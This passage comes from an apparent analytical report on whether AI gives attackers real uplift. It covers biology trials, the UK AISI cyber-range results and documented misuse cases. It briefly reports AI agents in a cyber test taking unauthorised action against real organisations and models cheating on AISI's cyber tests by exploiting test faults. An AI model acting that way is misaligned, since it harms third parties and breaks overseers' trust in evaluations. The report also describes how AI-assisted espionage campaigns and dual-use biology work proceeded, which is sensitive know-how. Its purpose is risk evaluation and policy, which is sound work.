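The design was looser than Active Site's. The study randomly assigned only the 47 participants with a technical background, who did the longer computing tasks. The other ten, who answered the questions, alternated between working with and without AI. This has the advantage of comparing people with themselves, but someone who used AI on one question may have learned something that helps with a later question without AI. That would tend to make the uplift look smaller, so it doesn't explain the result.

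A more serious limit is that the models could answer many of the questions alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49 per cent, while novices with AI scored 25 per cent. A novice who copied the model's answer would do well in the study, and this would count as a gain from AI even if the novice could not understand the answer or act on it. That may not matter to someone who needs only the answer, but laboratory work requires turning it into a series of actions.

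AI made little difference on one set of tasks, a long virology design problem, where the internet group scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53 per cent. The organisers had given every participant the scientific paper that described the key method. Zhang suggests that participants therefore had to read the right source but didn't have to search for it. If so, AI helps novices partly by finding the right document, which supports the sceptic's argument that a model helps people less when they already have good sources. But the organisers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so this one set of tasks can't settle whether the argument is right.

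Unlike the laboratory trial, which removed the safety filters, the study left the models' ordinary safeguards in place. About 90 per cent of the novices gave no sign of having difficulty getting past them. The models dated from 2025, before companies introduced many of their current protections.

### Small trials

At Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26 per cent of the time.

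The results of the second attempt are less clear. One more person succeeded in each group, which makes four of five with AI and two of five without, but the paper gives three of five for the group without AI. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which would have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that researchers in this field should aim for statistical significance, because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation. They recommend recording in detail where and how people go wrong. An earlier version of ChatGPT, for example, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Such observations help explain a result, as the notebooks from the Active Site trial later did. But they can't show how much AI helps on average, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to restrict a model. Active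 Site's trial also showed that a much larger study is possible.

Their advice on choosing tasks is more useful. They argue that a good task is one that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because otherwise there is little room for improvement. But hardly anyone may complete it with AI either, as happened with the core sequence in the Active Site trial. They therefore suggest dividing the task into segments and letting everyone attempt each one, even after failing an earlier segment. Active Site allowed this for some tasks, but only participants who had succeeded at growing cells could try to produce the virus.

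The most recent trial comes from Reflection, an American AI company that released its Beam model in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model that anyone can download, and an expert scored each plan. The average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine Beam users and eight Kimi K3 users scored zero, and a single Kimi K3 user scored 56.

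Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. The trial can't support this conclusion because it had no group that used only the internet. It could show only whether Beam was more helpful than Kimi K3. That was Reflection's main question, since it judged Beam by the risk it added beyond that of models already available. Ten people per group are also too few to rule out rare successes. Even if none of the ten users in a group had written a workable plan, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

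The single score of 56 may be the most important result of the trial. A catastrophic attack needs only one capable person, so the best participants' results matter more than the typical participant's. Reflection treated the score as an outlier that distorted the average, which is reasonable when comparing two models. The participant may have been lucky or unusually able, or may have used the model unusually well, and a larger trial could show which.

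### Trained biologists

People with training may gain more from AI than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, predicts that experts will gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, rather than entirely new abilities. It also suggests that scientists in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

Anthropic has run several trials with experts. In 2024 it tested 30 people on a mixture of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear questions and found no significant uplift from Claude 3. Its system cards describe later trials with clearer results. In a 2025 written exercise about reconstructing a virus, biologists with PhDs who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with 33 biologists with PhDs, the average score was 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without,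 a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

This probably reflects progress from one generation of models to the next, but Anthropic changed the tasks and the participants between trials, so the figures are not directly comparable. A multiple of a written score is also weak evidence of the chance of carrying out the work. This applies equally to the 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4 and the 1.70-fold uplift from Claude Sonnet 4 in the same planning trial. Correcting several mistakes in a plan can double its score, but the plan will still fail if one fatal mistake remains.

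*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that Anthropic's one laboratory trial, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift. A trial that small could have detected only an enormous effect. Published trials with experts have tested only written work, so nobody has measured practical uplift among the people most capable of an attack.

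### Why the results differ

Across the trials, gains were largest when participants only had to produce an answer, smaller when they had to turn the answer into a plan, and smallest when they had to make the plan work in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly distinguishes digital analysis from physical work.

That can't be the whole explanation, because many participants in the Active Site trial went wrong at a step they did on a computer. In the study with Scale AI, novices with AI did very well on a comparable DNA design task. Those novices had a clearly stated problem, while Active Site's volunteers had to work it out for themselves. The studies also used somewhat different models, though both included several from the first half of 2025.

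Comparing an odds ratio of 4.16 with a risk ratio of 1.42 exaggerates the contrast, because an odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio for the same results. The interval for a typical laboratory task also extends to 2.62, which is not far below the ratio of about 3.5 by which AI raised accuracy on written questions. There is good evidence that AI helps novices more on written tasks than on laboratory tasks, but only weak evidence of how much more.

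The trials therefore contradict the claim that mid-2025 models had turned ordinary novices into competent virologists, but not the claim that AI removes some obstacles. A novice who gets through the early steps six days sooner has more time for the hard ones, and an attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks. Only a longer trial can show whether the extra progress eventually leads to more completed projects.

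### What a decisive trial would need

A decisive trial would have to test current models and produce results while those models were still in use. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. In a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, one member of the Active Site team therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, each covering several models. Companies would still use quick tests for each release, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests.

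The trial cost $1.9 million, which by METR's figures is more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. Staffing is a greater obstacle, since four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. AI companies could share the expense, or government AI institutes could run the trials themselves.

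This schedule works only if a company can respond to a bad result. A company that runs its model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards a few months after release, but no company can do that with a model like Beam, which people can download and keep. For such models, the trial would have to come before release. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, but it released Beam on the evidence of the 20-person planning exercise and tests of the model alone.

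The participants would need better training in using AI. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, but 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Models can often diagnose a problem from a photograph. A determined attacker would have months to learn. Researchers could train one group until its members could reliably get correct answers from the model, and compare it with a group given only basic instruction. If the trained group did better, poor use of AI would explain part of the null result of 2025.

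Trials should also include a group of trained biologists working outside their own speciality, since the risk models suggest that they account for much of the danger. METR's post describes trials with experts as the next step and recommends starting pilot studies now. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define in original research than in a standard procedure.

The number of participants a trial needs depends on the question. The table uses the same formula and 80 per cent power as before, and assumes that 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without AI. The success rates for biologists are invented for illustration.

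| Question | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Does AI triple novices' success, to about 20%? | 76 |
| Does AI double novices' success, to 13.2%? | 250 |
| Can the trial show that AI adds less than 5 points, if it really adds nothing? | 305 |
| Does AI raise biologists' success from 50% to 65%? | 131 |

A trial needs more participants to show that AI adds little than to show that it adds a lot, so a trial designed only to detect a large effect cannot fully settle the dispute between sceptics and believers. A trial with 500 people would cost about $6 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, but it should cost less because much of the expense is fixed.

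Before the trial begins, companies, governments and outside critics would have to agree on what each result would mean. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed have already said how a fivefold uplift would affect their risk estimates. METR's post gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that people could now interpret, because the first trial established how novices perform without AI.

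An agreement could use the confidence interval rather than only whether the result is statistically significant. If the whole interval lay below 5 points, the claim that these models give novices substantial practical help would have failed, and companies could consider relaxing the safeguards that rest on it. If the whole interval lay above 10 points, the condition in Righetti's AI scenario would be nearly met, and companies would need their strongest safeguards working immediately. METR warns that such safeguards take months to develop, so companies should build them before a trial shows that they are necessary. If the interval covered both 5 and 10 points, neither side could claim victory, and the parties would keep the existing precautions and recruit more participants.

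## Attacks on simulated computer networks

A capability claim is much easier to test in computing than in biology. Researchers can simulate a company's network in software, let a model attack it and restore it for the next attempt. Security specialists call a simulated network for practising or testing attacks a cyber range. A range usually runs the same operating systems and programs as real companies, whereas Active Site's volunteers worked with harmless stand-ins for a virus. A model can attack a range by itself, so the test needs no volunteers, and a run takes hours rather than weeks.

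These tests carry some risk. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed the security of its tests. In its December tests, described below, the models had no internet access.

### AISI's results in 2026

Many hacking tests give a model one problem at a time. By April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could solve 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. But a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimated that people would need about 20 hours to complete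 them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. It averaged 22 steps across its attempts, and the next best model averaged 16.

The table gives the results for this range and two others. Shah (2026) quotes the May figures for Mythos in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

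| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
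| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview's improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, the newer version would get six or more of them about 18 per cent of the time. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the December results. At 95 per cent confidence, a model that succeeds in 12 of 12 runs has a true success rate of at least 78 per cent on that range.

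Zero Energy was also a much harder target. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models received only the goal of taking administrative control of the research systems.

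Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) led with the quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so its failures are weaker evidence than the Astra models' successes.

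The models had several advantages that most criminals would not have. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. Zero Energy had automatic security software, but no security team was watching for intruders. A setup error let the models reach internal systems without breaking through the outer ones, although they still had no login details. AISI compares this to starting with a foothold in the network, so the result is weak evidence about whether the models could break in from outside.

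### The claim that the tests settled

In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because AISI's simulated networks lacked active defenders and defensive software. Less than eight months later, it had a partial answer. One clear case is enough to confirm that some model can break through a hardened network, and AISI had 23 such cases. The test could also have produced a negative result, as it did for Sol.

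The tests showed that a current model, given a goal and initial access, can plan and carry out its own attack on a small, hardened network that no security team is watching. AISI said this supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. AISI had the evidence less than four months after OpenAI said it could not rule out that level of ability, far less time than Active Site needed to run its trial and publish the results.

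Zero Energy did not test the other ability in OpenAI's definition, exploiting unknown flaws in real critical systems. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra found exploitable flaws of this kind in browsers and operating systems by itself. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside company's tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the Hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

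The uplift claim remains open because, as Zorz (2026) points out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A range cannot show who will try to attack a real company or how often, so the attack claim is even further from being tested.

AISI's experts were surprised by how fast the models improved. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate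 and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

### From a company network to a power cut

Zero Energy, despite its name, does not simulate a power grid. An attacker who has taken over an electricity company's office computers still faces several obstacles to cutting off customers' power.

The first is a live security team, which could notice the intruder and disconnect the affected machines. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have given such a team 15 hours to do so. AISI says its result does not indicate whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network.

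The attacker also has to reach and understand operational technology, the specialised equipment that controls pumps, valves and switches. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the expertise and effort this equipment demands have often discouraged hackers, and that security experts think AI is making such attacks easier. Simulations give this view some support. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A month later, the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

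The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on physical equipment in its isolated industrial laboratory. In October 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the models had met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised system at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also moved the equipment, which is the closest any of these tests came to physical harm. But moving a machine is different from breaking it or keeping it out of service, and Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells cyber security services.

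Many industrial sites also have safety systems that shut down equipment when pressure or temperature gets too high. An attacker would usually have to defeat these systems to destroy a machine. An attacker who only wants to interrupt supply might not need to, because an automatic shutdown can itself interrupt supply. Staff can often restore service by operating valves or switches by hand, so losing the computers may not cause a long outage.

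Whether an outage becomes a catastrophe depends heavily on how long it lasts. In POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), the equipment maker Siemens Energy says utilities take months to recover. This is weak evidence that a blackout would last months, partly because Siemens Energy offers advice on closing the gap between exploit and recovery times, and because a utility can spend months repairing its computers after the power is back.

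An invented example shows how these obstacles combine. Suppose an attacker using AI has a 90 per cent chance of taking over a utility's office network, a 20 per cent chance of escaping the security team, a 30 per cent chance of gaining control of the industrial equipment and a 30 per cent chance of causing a day-long outage. If each figure assumes the earlier steps succeeded, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1.6 per cent. If the chance of taking over the office network were 5 per cent without AI and the others stayed the same, the overall chance would be 0.09 per cent.

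Any one attempt would still probably fail, but attempts may be cheap. At $168 each, 100 attempts would cost $16,800 in model usage. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 80 per cent. They would not be independent in practice, because utilities share warnings and the first few attempts would put other utilities on guard. But low costs matter more here than in biology, where each attempt may take months of laboratory work.

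### Doubts about realism

Sceptics can point to many differences between a range and a real company. AISI's April tests did not penalise a model for actions that would have set off alarms, so a noisy attack could succeed as easily as a quiet one. According to Zorz, Zero Energy ran without one of Windows' built-in protections, which did not work well on simulated machines, and without security updates from September 2026 onwards. It was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

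Some of these differences made the attack harder. An attacker has fewer ways into a small network, and nobody to trick if it has no employees. Missing updates are also realistic, especially in industry. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, written by a consultant to the industry, says that industrial control systems cannot install updates within three days. The lack of a security team is much harder to dismiss, because much of such a team's job is stopping intruders who get past the automatic defences.

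AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A model that exploits a fault in a test may get credit for an ability it lacks. The setup error in Zero Energy was such a fault, although the models could not have known it was unintended. AISI plans to repeat the test from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it, which should show how much the error affected the results.

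An older objection was that Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This counts against the claim that Mythos was unique, but it doesn't show that Mythos lacked the ability, and a second model with the same skill would give attackers another possible source of it.

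AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could help a model do better. Booz Allen's experience supports this. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that Claude Mythos was the only one of 18 models to complete an attack on a live network, until cheap added software closed the gap between it and the other models. A model's failure in a range may therefore reflect the tools it had rather than a lack of ability.

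This matters for models that anyone can download, because their users can remove the safeguards. In July AISI found that the best of these performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if that gap held, a downloadable model would match it between about January and April 2027. AISI warns that its finding does not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the most recent jumps. Even so, AISI could check the forecast against those dates by running new downloadable models on Zero Energy.

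### What a decisive test would include

A decisive test of the infrastructure claim would need a replica of a utility with real pumps or switches, working safety systems, staff who can take over by hand and a security team with its own AI tools. The attack would have to start outside the network, and it would count as a success only if it cut off supply for at least a day despite the staff's efforts to restore it. Suitable sites may already exist. *The FBI built a fake town to train agents for cyberattacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes the FBI's replica town in Huntsville, Alabama, which has a hospital, a power company and 200 servers.

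The security team should not know when an attack will come or whether the attacker is a model, a person or both, because a team that expects an attack will be unusually alert. To measure uplift, the organisers would need three groups of human attackers with similar skills. The first would have ordinary hacking tools, the second would have the same tools plus the public version of a model, and the third would have the same tools plus a version without safeguards. If only the third group did better than the first, the safeguards would be working, and the danger would depend on how long they held and how soon a downloadable model became as capable.

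Showing that a model is unlikely to succeed would take many more runs than showing that it is dangerous. If a model failed 12 times out of 12, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take 59 runs, all failures. At 15.4 hours each, a security team would have to monitor them for about 900 hours. With a 5 per cent success rate, someone who attacked 100 similar utilities could still succeed against five of them.

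Nobody can build a copy of a national grid, so researchers would have to calculate the last step. Grid operators already use computer models to work out what happens when a power station or major line fails. Researchers could enter the failures that attackers caused in the replica into these models and predict how many homes would lose power, and for how long. They could check the method against ordinary breakdowns and storms, which disable real equipment every year.

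## Records of real misuse

Records of real attacks can reveal things that no simulated attack would, because real attackers choose their own targets and models and aren't bound by an organiser's rules. But real attacks aren't set up as experiments, so investigators have to work out afterwards what difference the AI made.

To support an uplift claim, a record has to show that the event happened, who was responsible, what the AI contributed, and how the attacker would have done without it. If police prove that a burglar used satellite navigation to find a house, they have shown the first three, but not that the burglar would have failed to find it with a paper map. Most published records of AI misuse also don't show how the attacker would have done without the AI.

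### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic detected the group in September 2025 and was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, but CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* began by reporting at least 30 breaches.

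Outsiders had little evidence to check. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can use these traces to find out whether the same group attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher based in Britain, complained that Anthropic had published none. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the publication "90% Flex 10% Value". Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. This helps the recipients defend themselves but doesn't let anyone else check the account.

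The evidence about who was responsible is also incomplete. Klein said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Anyone who wanted to look Chinese could imitate that schedule. The overlapping infrastructure is probably stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could use their own in private, and suggested they might have wanted to be seen.

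Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. But Claude also reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. The day after publishing its summary, Anthropic corrected the speed of the attack from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The corrected rate is hundreds of times lower, and outsiders had no published logs in which they could have found the mistake.

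The uplift from Claude doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work depends on how that work would otherwise have been done. If people would have done it all by hand, Claude let each operator do the work of five to ten people. Klein estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about 10. But the group relied heavily on standard open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which automate a good deal of hacking without AI. If such tools could have done half of Claude's share, the gain would fall to the work of between three and five and a half people per operator. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had really accelerated. Klein also said that people had to build the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation.

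The case is good evidence that attackers used a model to carry out much of a real espionage campaign. It is weaker evidence of how much they gained, because the only estimate comes from the company whose model they used.

### A year of banned accounts

One campaign cannot show a trend, so *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

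The score adds its three parts, whereas most risk models multiply theirs. In a multiplied score, an attacker with no victim would get zero. Guru and colleagues wanted such an attacker to still receive a score, so that Anthropic could respond before anyone was harmed. Adding is sensible for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, but it means an account can score highly without having done any damage. Guru and colleagues say the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

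Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in the higher-risk share. Suppose 300 low-risk and 300 higher-risk attackers use Claude in each half of the year. If investigators document 200 of the low-risk attackers and 100 of the others in the first half, the higher-risk share is 33 per cent. If they document 200 and 255 in the second half, the share is 56 per cent, although the attackers have not changed. But Guru and colleagues report that more accounts were asking for the kind of help attackers need once inside a network. This makes a real change more plausible, but better detection could also have uncovered more of those requests.

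Most of the accounts were still preparing for attacks. About 69 per cent asked for help developing tools, mainly malicious software, while only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used Claude to move between machines inside a network. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. This fits the claim that AI lets unskilled people do more dangerous things, but doesn't prove it, because there was no way to observe what the same people would have done without Claude.

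### The cyber cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These are four of its cyber cases.

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Emails from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 national identity records |
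| Chinese-speaking group, including two students | About 50 | Data on students and citizens, and access to a retailer's live systems |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 organisations |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang | No total given | Over a terabyte from a technology provider, and access to an airline's passenger records |

This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the groups. Microsoft had also described one of the Russian group's methods in July, infecting hotel guests' devices through the hotels' WiFi, which provides some outside support. These records are therefore easier to check than the one from 2025.

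Anthropic defined uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without it, and considered speed, scale and depth. It did not measure the harm they would have caused without AI. It judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is most persuasive for the activist, who, working alone, got into a third of the targets and built a search engine for stolen personal data. But skilled individuals broke into large organisations before AI, and Anthropic did not compare the activist with others who worked alone.

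The cases also suggest that automation is not a reliable measure of danger. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from stolen data, and a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions. None of the cyber cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic says Mythos's safeguards greatly reduce the model's ability to do harmful cyber work, but there may also be no recorded cases because attackers lacked access to it or escaped detection.

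The claim closest to a physical attack comes from the ShinyHunters gang. After breaking into an energy company, the gang said it could remotely control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reported this claim without confirming it, and did not report any change in how the chargers worked. The gang makes its money by threatening to leak stolen data, so it has a reason to exaggerate its power over a victim.

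Even if the claim is true, the danger depends on the number of chargers, which Anthropic did not give. A home charger often draws about 7 kilowatts. Switching off 1,000 at once would remove 7 megawatts of demand, which a national grid could easily absorb. Switching off 100,000 would remove 700 megawatts, comparable to the output of a large power station. A test on a few chargers, with the energy company's cooperation, could have shown whether the criminals had control.

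### The government warnings of autumn 2026

Governments see attacks on many organisations, whichever model the attackers use. On 3 November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Experts had by then seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

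AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total number of attacks stays the same. If criminals carried out 1,000 attacks every month and the share using AI grew from 5 to 30 per cent, the number of AI-assisted attacks would increase sixfold, from 50 to 300 a month. The NCSC says that AI increases attackers' speed and scale while cutting their costs, which makes a rise in the total likely. To confirm it, the agency would have to publish counts of all attacks, with and without AI.

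In the United States, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported "numerous incidents" involving automated AI attack tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA thought the tools increased the speed and scale of attacks without changing attackers' techniques. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reported that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached.

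The FBI's warning of 5 December gave no count of incidents either. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) adds that people still direct the attacks. But Constantin reported that the FBI did publish 102 internet addresses and technical traces of the ARTEX tool. Defenders can search their own records for these, which Anthropic's 2025 published account did not allow them to do. The warning calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order requires the term, so the wording does not imply that the attackers have a machine more intelligent than people.

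Private companies have supplied some of the missing numbers. Microsoft linked ARTEX to a group aligned with the Chinese state, whose AI agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the group gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike, a security company, linked the tool to another China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine, a success rate below 5 per cent. These accounts describe actual intrusions, so they are stronger evidence of harm than the 8,427 ARTEX control panels counted on the internet between June and November. Researchers and authorised testers also use the tool.

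None of these figures shows that attackers have disrupted a power or water supply. The FBI counts government and law enforcement as critical infrastructure sectors, so its description would cover an attack on a police force's email. The Hacker News points out that CISA's alert does not separate attempts from successful break-ins. Anthropic, Microsoft and CrowdStrike mainly describe stolen data, compromised accounts and malicious software. A report from a company that investigates breaches of industrial equipment would be more useful if it traced an intruder from a utility's office computers to the control system, identified the commands that AI had sent, and recorded any damage or loss of supply.

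RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports an NCSC assessment that attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure, at scale, by 2028. The forecast sets a date but doesn't quantify "at scale".

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up* (2026) that the cluster drew attention to AI. But the government and the companies said there was no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the outages or that they were connected. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

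The outages aroused suspicion partly because they followed weeks of warnings about AI attacks. But independent failures sometimes occur close together. If major outages happened at random at an average rate of one a week, a week with four or more would occur about once a year. A cluster like November's is therefore weak evidence of a common cause, and even weaker evidence that the cause was AI.

News coverage can strengthen the impression without containing a false statement. Skinner mentioned the outages immediately after describing the FBI's warning about AI, and Greig followed CISA's alert with a list of recent incidents at federal departments. Neither said AI caused those events, but readers could easily assume it did. According to Skinner, officials blamed technical problems for most of the disruption, although the Agriculture Department reported a cyber security incident. That incident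 is not evidence of AI misuse unless investigators find that the intruders used AI.

Organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and hasty repairs can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence gave this as the reason for the National Security Agency's outage. AI may therefore have contributed indirectly to this outage without anyone misusing it, and a list of "AI-related outages" that included it would overstate the number of attacks.

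### Five biological cases

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Most of the scientists worked in places where the company does not offer its services and reached Claude through resellers or other disguised connections.

| Subject | What Anthropic observed | Claude's contribution |
|---|---|---|
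| Chikungunya virus | A grant application for research on making the virus spread more easily and evade immunity, planned for a military institute | A filter blocked the application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| Bird flu | Several weeks of planning and analysis on how the virus adapts to mammals | Mainly clerical help from two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A grant application from a state-linked laboratory | Drafted the whole application in about an hour |
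| Animal venoms | A catalogue of toxins and software to design new ones, with a stated medical purpose | Helped develop both |
| Bacterial toxins and viral proteins | Redesign work for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports |

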